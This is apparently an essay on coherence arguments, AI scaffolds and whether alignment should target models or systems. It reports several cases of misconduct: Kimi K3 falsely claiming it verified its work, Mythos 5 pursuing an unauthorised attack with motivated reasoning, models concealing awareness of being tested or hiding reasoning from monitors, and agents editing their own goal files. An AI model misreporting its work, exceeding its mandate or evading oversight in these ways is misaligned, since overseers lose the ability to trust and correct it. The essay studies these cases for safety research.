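A model can also take over the design of a scaffold while the scaffold remains separate. Li, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 study how another model, LongCat-2.0, behaved on three engineering tasks and revise its scaffold over four rounds. The revised scaffold included instructions to find out what the scoring program rewarded, to try a bigger change when progress stalled, and to restore the best result before finishing. LongCat-2.0's average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same kind. GPT-5.5 also gained 0.03 from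 the new scaffold, but scores on unrelated tasks did not clearly improve.

An independent check is harder to hand over to the model. *Finding the Right Fit* examines the 45 command-line tasks that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the model's final report claimed that it had verified every requirement.

One of these tasks was to design the circuits of a simple games console so that its picture matched a reference image exactly. Kimi K3 did not have the reference, so it wrote its own simulation of the console to compare against. It made some real repairs, but a few differences remained. It then compared frame 60 of its simulation with frame 40 of the circuit's output, found no differences and reported that the picture was perfect, although 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong.

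The openJiuwen scaffold had prompted Kimi K3 to check its work again before finishing, and the model spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison. In a different scaffold, Kimi K3 repaired the remaining fault and passed, so the model was able to do the task. The reminder in openJiuwen failed because it let the model choose its own test. The grader caught the error by comparing the picture with a reference that the model could not see or change.

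## What the cases mean for coherence arguments

According to the coherence argument, capable agents will act as if they maximized one utility function. In an AI product, the "agent" could be the model, whose weights are the same in every call; a single run, which is the model plus the text that builds up in its context during one task; or the whole system, including its records, checks and bank account. One of these can be coherent when another is not. For example, the agent in UK AISI's exercise pursued its attack steadily through a long run, although the model inside it often answered that the attack was out of scope.

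### Who pays for a circular preference

A model has no money to lose to a money pump. When Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, the shop's balance fell, but the model stayed the same. The loss gave Anthropic a reason to improve the system, which it could do by changing the model, the purchasing procedure or the spending limits.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways incoherence can lead to change. The agent can reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it can make it more coherent, or more coherent competitors can beat it. Grace adds that makers and users who want to keep their money have much the same reason as the agent to stop the waste incoherence causes.

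Sometimes the loss comes from how the parts combine. In one of Grace's examples, a user refuses to pay $13 for a red ball. The user's AI assistant, which values red balls more on Tuesdays, then buys one for $15. Neither has circular preferences, but together they have paid $15 for something the user didn't think was worth $13. The user could look for an assistant with steadier tastes, or just set a spending limit of $12.

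Defenders of the coherence argument point out that training can make the model itself more coherent. If a training program scores an agent's results, runs that go in circles will score badly, and the program will adjust the weights to avoid them. But developers often train a model inside its scaffold. If the scaffold already stops the circles, they no longer lower the score, so training is less likely to remove the preferences that cause them.

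### A record that stops the cycle

Suppose a model prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and $10. If a trader keeps offering these swaps, the model makes ten of them and ends up with B and no money.

Now suppose the scaffold records every good the system has held and how much money the system had at the time, and blocks any swap that would return the system to an earlier good with less money than it had then.

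| Trader's offer | Model's choice | Scaffold's check | Holdings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for A plus $1 | Accept | B is not in the record, so the swap goes ahead | B and $9 |
| C for B plus $1 | Accept | C is not in the record, so the swap goes ahead | C and $8 |
| A for C plus $1 | Accept | The system had A with $10 and would now have it with $7, so the scaffold refuses | C and $8 |

The model still has its circular preferences and will accept the third swap whenever the trader offers it. But the loss is now limited, because the system can pay only for swaps that lead to a good it has not held before. With n goods, it can make at most n − 1 such swaps, so with three goods it can lose at most $2.

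Whether the $2 is a loss depends on whose preferences count. The model's preferences don't settle this, because they rank every stopping point below another. The model prefers B with $9 to A with $10, and C with $8 to B with $9. It would pay a dollar to get from C back to A, so it prefers A with $10 to C with $8. If the owner's preferences count and the owner values all three goods equally, the system has wasted $2. If C is worth $5 more to the owner than A, the system has gained $3.

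### A rule or a utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has proved a small theorem that helps explain why the record works. It concerns an agent that has a price for moving from any situation to any other. If nobody can lead it back to its starting point at a net cost to the agent, and it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, then it must demand payment to go from C to A. The model in the example breaks this condition, so a trader can keep taking money from it.

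The system also breaks the condition, because it will never demand payment to go from C to A, yet nobody can pump money from it for long. The theorem doesn't cover the system because Shah's proof assumes that an agent's price depends only on its present situation and the one on offer, and the system's price also depends on its record. Shah says a critic might reject this assumption.

The record also determines whether the system has a utility function. A system that starts with C and $8 will pay a dollar to swap C for A, but one that reached C and $8 after holding A and B will refuse the same swap. No utility function over goods and money fits both choices, because the holdings and the offer are identical.

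A utility function over whole histories can fit the system's behavior. It could add a point for every swap that the model wants and the record allows, and subtract a point for any other swap. But this only restates the system's rule. If the trader offers a new good, D, no one can use the function to predict the system's response without first finding out what the model prefers. The system follows a rule, but it doesn't have a goal in the ordinary sense of something it is trying to get.

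The scaffold could instead store a ranking, such as C over B over A, and use it to decide every swap. The system would then have a utility function over goods, though the model would no longer influence these choices. Three goods can be ranked in six ways without ties. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a well-known statement of the coherence argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledges that any consistent ordering would prevent an agent from paying to go in circles. The threat of a money pump therefore gives the designer a reason to store some ranking, but no reason to choose any particular one.

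### Whether coherence limits behaviour

Shah argued that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes the function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does in each situation and 0 to everything else. So knowing that a machine maximizes expected utility is not enough to conclude that it will gather resources or resist being switched off. We also need a reason to think that it cares about outcomes. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo broadly agreed with Shah but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested.

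With an AI product, the separate reason is often easy to find because someone has written the desired outcome into the system. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and the coding agents had a list of features to finish. Shah's argument shows that mathematics alone can't prove that an intelligent machine has goals, but it is less reassuring when the machine's owner has given it a goal.

Grace replies to Shah that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out, and that behaviour can look coherent from outside while the preferences behind it conflict. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at first, and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could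 explain these choices by supposing that the assistant enjoys agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change.

Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying being there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple in it agrees.

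Engineers can sometimes see such a conflict in an AI product's log. The system in the swap example seems to settle on C, but in its log they would see the model try to buy back A every time. This gives the owner only a weak reason to retrain the model, because a blocked swap costs little more than a call to the model. A commenter on Grace's essay made the more general point that an easy fix for one money pump reduces the incentive to make a deeper change.

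Grace expects a reformed agent to resemble the old one with less conflict. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will also pursue its goals more forcefully because it wastes less. When the owner does the reforming, however, the system's goals may differ greatly from the model's own tendencies. Claudius tended to please customers, but Anthropic's new procedures pushed the shop toward profit.

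In the discussion that followed, Shah accepted that this force could strengthen an agent's existing goals, but said that the weak step was the inference from intelligence to having any goals. Ngo objected, in a comment on Grace's essay, that nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to have the internal preferences Grace describes. Grace tentatively identifies a preference by its tendency to produce certain actions, so the definition again depends on behaviour.

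Ngo compares expected utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor would not learn how a liver works by trying to design an artificial one with as many health points as possible. Ngo says such a score could still help doctors decide whom to treat first. Utility may be useful for composite systems in the same limited way. An owner can add up what the system gains and loses without knowing what the model prefers, but can't use the total to predict how the model will behave in a different scaffold.

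### Options that an agent does not rank

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) challenges the mathematics behind the coherence argument. The most cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It does not cover losses. Money-pump arguments do, but they rely on further assumptions about how the agent will act.

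Thornley focuses on the axiom of *completeness*, which requires an agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may do neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*.

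Such a gap seems to allow a money pump. The person trades the egg plus a dollar for the album, then trades the album for the egg alone, and ends up a dollar worse off. Thornley proposes a policy to prevent this: the agent never chooses an option if it prefers one it turned down earlier. Under this policy, the person keeps the album, because they have already turned down the egg plus a dollar, which they prefer to the egg alone. Keeping the album doesn't go against their preferences, because they didn't prefer the egg to the album.

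A scaffold can easily follow this policy, since it only needs a list of rejected options. But Thornley's proof that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences assumes that they contain no cycles. In the swap example, the policy has to overrule the model after one swap. Taking B with $9 means turning down A with $10, which the model prefers to C with $8, so the system must refuse C. If the trader offers C again, the system can't take it because it once turned down A with $10, and it can't keep B because it has now turned down C. The simpler record avoids this problem because it always lets the system keep what it has.

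Shah replied that the small theorem about prices is itself a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that the theorem rules out cycles but does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility. They agreed on most of the substance and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Thornley's result means that a composite system can avoid sure losses without a complete ranking in either the model or the scaffold.

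### Committees with vetoes

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that a composite can be safe from money pumps without having a utility function. It describes a committee in which every member has a utility function and can veto any change. For any finite set of options, preferences without cycles match those of some such committee. Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, whose combined choices depend on which traders have become rich.

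A pizza order shows how this works. John and David must share a pizza, and rate three toppings as follows.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

The committee's two members, John and David, both agree to replace mushroom with pepperoni. But John vetoes any change to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from it. If a veto in both directions meant that two toppings were equally good, anchovy would equal both mushroom and pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni. Yet the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so no utility function fits its preferences. Nobody can pump money from the committee, because each member vetoes any change he considers worse.

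Many scaffolds resemble a committee whose members have vetoes, with a model that proposes actions and an evaluator or a person who can block them. One coherent member is enough to stop such a committee from losing money by trading in a circle. Suppose this member has a fixed ranking, prefers more money to less and vetoes any swap that leaves it worse off. A series of swaps that returned to the same good with less money would leave it worse off overall, so at least one swap must make it worse off, and it would veto that swap. A majority vote gives no such protection, and can produce a cycle even when every member's ranking is coherent.

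Vetoes also block deals that would help everyone. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth reports that Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, had shown the earlier conclusion was wrong. Suppose John and David start with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. They can switch from mushroom to anchovy, or from anchovy to pepperoni, but they block both changes. If each gives up one veto, they will have anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. John's average utility rises from 1.5 to 2, and David's from 2 to 2.5. When the offers are less evenly balanced, they can give up their vetoes at random, with probabilities that leave the amount of anchovy unchanged. Once they have made every deal of this kind, the committee acts like a single utility maximizer.

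Copies of a model playing different roles may never make such deals, but the essay notes that a designer or a training process could settle the conflicts in advance. This possibility does push the system toward a single utility function. The essay also lists weaknesses in its argument, which requires the members to expect the same offers and assumes that they plan ahead when they make the contract but not when they trade. Real organizations can also fail to collect such gains. In Cyert and March's account, managers never settle how much of one goal to give up for another.

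### A coherent whole can still be dangerous

If a scaffold makes up for the model's inconsistency, the system may be the kind of goal-pursuer that the coherence argument warns about. Some defenders of the argument say it was always about such systems. They argue that long tasks require coherence, so anything that can complete a complicated project over many months must direct thousands of actions toward one result, whatever its parts are like. The Fermat project supports this view, since its agents contradicted one another for 11 days and still finished the proof.

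The system's goal may at least be easier to inspect, because people can read and change a goal in a file but can't yet reliably read one from a model's weights. But the file doesn't determine how the model will pursue the goal. For example, UK AISI's written task was to retrieve data from a simulated network, and it didn't call for deceiving a stranger.

Limits on what a system can do offer stronger protection. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* gives the example of a chess program that considers only legal moves. It plays far better than any human and never tries to hack its way out of the game. The program can pursue victory relentlessly without causing harm because it can only make moves on the board. An agent with a command line and open internet access has no such limit unless someone builds one.

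### Losses that the record misses

A rule stops only the losses its designer anticipated and described. The record in the swap example fails if it lasts for only one run. The system then starts each run with an empty record, makes two more swaps and loses another $2, so the $10 is gone after five runs. The record also fails if the trader gives A a new name that the scaffold doesn't recognize. And because it tracks only money and goods, not debts, it wouldn't have stopped the vending agent from offering $50 in store credit for $1, which left the shop with more cash and a much larger debt.

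The same rule can block sensible purchases. Grace mentions a traveller who wants to see Paris, so pays to fly there and then pays to fly home. A scaffold that recorded only location and money would block the ticket home, because it would return the traveller to the starting point with less money. Its designer could add "has seen Paris" to the record, but would then have to decide which other experiences count. If the record includes enough of them, no situation ever repeats and the rule never blocks anything. This illustrates Shah's argument that any series of payments can be reasonable for someone who values the right details.

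A spending cap avoids some of these problems because it limits the loss whatever trick the trader uses. But it also limits good purchases, and a patient trader can take the full amount every time the cap resets. A model with coherent preferences about everything its owner values would not need a separate rule for each trick. This matters most against opponents that search for weaknesses, as the programs that beat KataGo did. A coherent model could still lose money to a customer who lied about the facts.

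### Models that rebuild their scaffolds

A capable model might also write a more coherent scaffold to replace a patchwork of rules. The model doesn't have to be coherent to do this, just as a person with conflicting wishes can write a consistent set of rules. Claude Opus 4.8 has revised another model's scaffold and raised that model's scores.

In that experiment, researchers asked for the revision and chose the tasks that measured success. A model with circular preferences would have no single ranking to copy into a new scaffold, so the result would depend on its instructions, the score it was trying to improve, or whichever preference was active when it wrote the code. The owner can also prevent the model from editing the scaffold without approval. These replies are weaker for a system allowed to improve itself over many rounds, because one coherent version could preserve its goal in every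 later version.

Competition can produce coherence even if no model aims for it. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of self-copying machines with random reflexes. In some machines, these reflexes turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Machines that waste effort on such cycles should lose out to machines that don't. The effect on AI depends on what developers copy. If they copy a model and its scaffold together, a cycle that the scaffold makes harmless can survive in the model indefinitely.

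### The case against expecting strong coherence

Some critics doubt that *strong coherence* will appear at any level. A strongly coherent agent always chooses the action with the highest expected value under one fixed utility function. No known animal does this. The critics think training instead builds many habits, each tied to the situations in which it worked, and that more training need not merge them into one goal. They also observe that people gain power by earning money, studying and making useful friends, and that working out what they really want takes time away from this. An agent whose values can change also may not want to fix them forever.

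Grace acknowledges that humans have stayed incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, and cites the *Allais paradox*. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first choice gives the second choice, so no utility function fits both preferences.

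The usual reply is that humans can't rewrite their own brains, while an advanced AI might be able to edit itself or design its successor. Grace also points out that well-designed computers have quickly done things that took humans a very long time to develop. *Utility Engineering* provides some evidence for this reply, since it found that more capable models' choices between written outcomes fitted a single ranking better. Firms are evidence against it, because they can survive for decades without settling which of their goals matters most. Neither finding shows what a system that could redesign itself would do.

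A system can also be dangerous without strong coherence, as the attack by Mythos 5 showed.

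## Where alignment effort should go

A model and the system around it can behave very differently, so researchers disagree about which to align. Some start with the system because people can read and edit its goals and plans, while others start with the model because its tendencies carry over into every product that uses it. Researchers also need to study the connection between the two, such as whether a written plan guides what the model does.

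### Goals in plain English

Seth Herd made an early case for aligning the system in 2023, soon after AutoGPT appeared. It has five steps.

1. Developers will build capable agents by putting language models in loops, because this is cheap and makes the models more useful.
2. Such an agent takes its goals as ordinary text, so its owner can add goals such as avoiding harm and accepting correction.
3. The model has learned how people use these words and can balance several goals.
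4. The agent plans in English, so people or checking programs can catch a bad plan before the agent carries it out.
5. These measures cost little, so commercial developers may adopt them.

The first step has held up well, since most agent products now work this way. The replays of the attack on a software project partly support the second and third steps. An explicit ban usually stopped Mythos 5, but a ban helps only if somebody thinks to write one.

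The fourth step looks weaker than it did in 2023. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Herd never regarded plain-language goals as a complete solution, and had warned that models might hide information in their text and that transcripts would soon be too long for people to read.

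### A risk estimate that depends on readable plans

In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the stronger claim that *language agents*, which store their goals, beliefs and plans as text, greatly reduce the risk of people losing control of AI. They argued that these agents do so by avoiding three problems with AI trained by trial and error.

One problem is rewarding the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted an AI to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. Another problem is that an AI can learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. An AI trained to open chests where keys were scarce also tried to collect keys for their own sake when there were plenty. A third problem is that people can't easily tell why a neural network acts as it does. A language agent can take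 "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" as its goal, work out that spare keys are useless, and write its plan where people can read it.

To estimate the effect, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from figures that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming any earlier steps had happened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wanted to know the risk if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, so they multiplied only the last four probabilities.

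| Step | Carlsmith's figures | Large effect of language agents | Modest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some AGI meets a situation that leads it to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| It gains enough power to disempower humanity permanently | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four multiplied together | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

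These reductions are illustrative, not measured. They also all depend on the assumption that an agent's written goals and plans are a good guide to what it will do, so they could all fail together. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the assumption is wrong and the original 10% risk still applies. The total risk is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.05%, or about 2%, which is about 40 times the 0.05% estimate.

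Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that even if the model inside an agent had secret goals, it would have no reason to mislead, because nobody tells it that its output drives an agent. That premise is no longer true of most products, since prompts like Codex's describe the tools the model can use. Training a model inside its scaffold also brings back the problem of rewarding the wrong thing, because a badly chosen score can shape the model even if its owner later states the goal clearly.

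The second reply was that a model keeps nothing between calls, so it would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could find it. This argument is better than the first, but people have to look in the right place. In the UK AISI tests, for example, information passed between agents through public messages on GitHub.

They also doubted that biased reasoning would be a serious problem, because GPT-4 did not show it when they repeated an earlier experiment. However, Mythos 5 later produced many invalid arguments for continuing its attack. Their argument still holds where the text does guide the agent, and a written goal is much easier to correct than one hidden in a network's weights.

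### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal. His argument for *comprehensive AI services* starts from how people develop AI.

1. AI improves through research and development, and people can automate that work one task at a time.
2. The automated research produces more and more services, each of which performs some task for its users.
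3. Together, these services can do everything people wanted from a general agent, including developing new services.
4. People can therefore have very capable AI without giving one agent broad, lasting goals. Agents are one product among many.

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* applies this idea to important decisions. Some models propose plans, others evaluate them, people choose among them, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan, so no component needs to control the whole process.

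Drexler revisited *Reframing Superintelligence* after four years and judged that its account of AI development fitted events quite well, though language models were very different from the technology he had anticipated. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing before ChatGPT that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of interacting services.

One general model can now provide many of these services, as in Anthropic's web projects, so they are less separate than this picture suggests. If every stage uses copies of one model, a harmful tendency in that model can get through all of them. Critics also argue that any component able to plan a solution to a very hard problem would be so generally intelligent that people would have to align it anyway. Many customers also want an agent that can, for example, run a whole shop, and won't be satisfied with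 separate services for pricing and ordering.

A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model* also objects that a system of well-behaved parts can still drift toward outcomes nobody wants, as companies made up of good people sometimes do. The reader adds that systems with many parts can resist changes to their goals, and gives corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies as examples.

### Safety built into the architecture

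Proposals for *safety-first cognitive architectures* turn similar ideas into rules for designing a scaffold. The designer splits planning, memory and reasoning among components that exchange readable messages. Each component gets only the knowledge, computing power and permissions it needs. Separate programs, models or people check proposed actions, and an operator can pause the system and edit its plans. Supporters argue that specialized parts such as databases are more reliable than a network's memory, so a safe design need not perform worse than an unsafe one. They also expect such designs to work with future models.

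The evidence supports strict limits more strongly than dividing the work among models. In Anthropic's shop, requiring a person to approve purchases worked better than adding a supervising agent built on the same model. Supporters may also underestimate the cost, since Anthropic's game-making scaffold cost far more to run than the model alone.

The essay *Scaffolded LLMs* accepts that readable messages help, but raises three less obvious concerns.

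- **Selection by copying.** Programmers tend to copy and extend open-source scaffolds that are capable and profitable. A scaffold that is good at following "make me as much money as possible" may spread even if it is dangerous. More speculatively, a system that found ways to get people to copy it would spread fastest.
- **Misleading language.** Some strings of text cause models to behave in strange ways that a human reader could not predict. Ordinary instructions can be ambiguous too. According to one user, AutoGPT was asked to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes and then tried to report them to the UK tax authority.
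- **Easy self-modification.** A file labelled "goal" is convenient for inspectors, but also for a misbehaving agent that wants to change its own instructions. Changing a network's weights with the same precision would be much harder.

An operator can address the last concern by not letting the agent edit its goals, but this doesn't protect people from someone else's agent. The essay offers little evidence about how common these problems are. It was also written when scaffolds were simple. Companies with their own reasons to avoid scandals now build many of the most widely used scaffolds.

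### The case for working on the model

A scaffold passes on the tendencies of the model it calls. For example, in the same simulated exercises, Mythos 5 often tried to deliver malicious code, while Opus 5.5 never did. The shop agent also stayed eager to please after its scaffold changed.

A careful scaffold also protects only the people who use it. Anyone who can call a model can write a new scaffold without the checks, as ChaosGPT's creator did by giving AutoGPT a destructive goal. Alignment training is part of the model, so it remains when the scaffold changes, though someone who downloads the weights may be able to train it away.

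Developers also drop parts of a scaffold when better models no longer need them. When Anthropic's engineers stopped dividing coding work into sprints, the evaluator could no longer stop bad work early. Developers can therefore remove a part that limits harm as a side effect, for reasons unrelated to safety.

### How far alignment training carries over

The case for directing alignment effort at the model depends on whether training in one kind of situation improves behaviour in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often, in fictional dilemmas, it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

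| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these examples with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

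The last result is the most surprising, because the AI in those examples took no actions and faced no temptation, yet the training worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered too. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

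Training a model on the situations used to test it can make it look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in other situations.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also from 2026, reports less success. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs making good choices, and a second copy on documents about AIs making bad ones. A third copy got neither set. All three then had the same reasoning training. The documents about good choices helped on multiple-choice questions that closely resembled them. But the first two copies scored about the same on chat tests, and all three scored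 about the same on tests of agents.

These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's. OpenAI used one collection of fictional scenarios and deliberately left out later safety training, while Anthropic combined documents about Claude's principles with carefully written examples. In one of Anthropic's experiments, training on documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Together the studies suggest that the content of the training matters more than its theme.

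Training on good behaviour alone can leave a model's values undetermined. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents about how they should behave, with a different description for each model, and then trained both on identical examples. The models learned different values.

*Teaching Claude Why* used older models and a limited set of tests, and its researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. By May 2026 Anthropic was using the paper's methods on its new production models, but Mythos 5 still carried out its attack in July. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

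*Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends training models on the rare decisions that matter most, such as whether to help copy their own weights out of the company when a user argues that this would prevent a disaster. The essay compares this to teaching a network to recognize forks. A network that has seen only forks with three to five tines may fail on one with two, so its training set should include unusual forks.

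Alignment training has to fit with the rest of a model's training, and the essay describes how it could backfire otherwise. If developers train a model to seek power and then add a little training to make it conclude that it is only a helpful assistant, a model that reasons well may decide that this conclusion is false.

### Checking the connection

Even a well-trained model can behave differently once a scaffold gives it tools and a role. Kutasov and colleagues trace much of Claude 4's misbehaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations improved the model's behaviour in test dilemmas, although it never needed to use the tools in training. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. A company that renames its assistant may therefore weaken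 the model's alignment without knowing it.

Testers need to evaluate the complete system as well as the model. If they change only the scaffold, then only the model, they can see which change affects the behaviour. They should publish the prompts, tools, permissions, memory settings and time limits with the results. Otherwise a buyer can't tell whether a good safety score will carry over to a different product.

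Researchers also need to know whether a model's written reasons match what drives its behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. It trains two copies of a model together, one to turn the original model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description, and the other to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

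When Anthropic used this method on Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. A monitor that read only the model's output would have missed these cases. The method's descriptions can be misleading because training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful explanation. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

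### How European law divides the work

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats models and systems separately. Under the Act, a model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

Companies that provide *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task, must document them and tell businesses that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

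The duties for systems depend mainly on how they are used. A provider of a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants, must manage its risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The business using the system must assign people to oversee it. Under the EU AI Act, most of these duties were to start in August 2026, but EU institutions have moved to postpone them, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

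This division leaves a gap for general agents. An ordinary coding assistant or an agent running a snack shop is usually not high-risk, so the strictest duties for systems don't apply to its scaffold. Its model may have passed extensive tests, but in a different scaffold. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers partly addresses this by asking them to test models with tools and scaffolding similar to those the models will be used with.

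### Three failures in a refund agent

A company whose agent handles refunds might face three different failures, and each needs a different remedy.

Suppose the agent approves one kind of valid request 80% of the time. Two customers with identical cases will then get different answers 32% of the time. The scaffold can reduce this to 11% by taking a majority of five independent answers, or to zero by deciding clear cases in ordinary code. To confirm the improvement, the company should replay the same requests many times with the same model in the old and new scaffolds. It should also compare the answers with decisions by experienced staff, because an agent can be consistently wrong.

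The second failure is a wrong specification. The company wants to give customers 30 days from delivery, but its written policy counts from the date of the order. Someone has to correct the policy, because voting would not help and a more obedient model would apply the mistake more reliably. If several different models read the policy and make the same unwanted decision, the text is probably at fault, and if they disagree, it may be ambiguous. Staff can find such errors by deciding a sample of cases themselves before they see the agent's answers.

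Finally, if the agent is told to reduce refunds, it might falsely tell customers that their warranties have expired. The scaffold can check each statement against the company's records and block false ones, which limits the damage immediately. But the model may lie about something the records don't cover, or in another company's product, so its maker also needs to change its training.

To find out whether the new training worked, the maker should test the model under different names, with different tools and in unrelated jobs, such as negotiating with a supplier. If the model stops lying only in refund cases, the training has fixed just a symptom. The maker needs to run many tests, because a model that lies in 3% of such situations has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 tests without a lie. The maker should also look for signs that the model recognized that it was being tested.

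A single incident can require work on both the system and the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's attacks during security testing partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Better isolation could have kept the agents away from real targets, but it would not have corrected these faults in the models.
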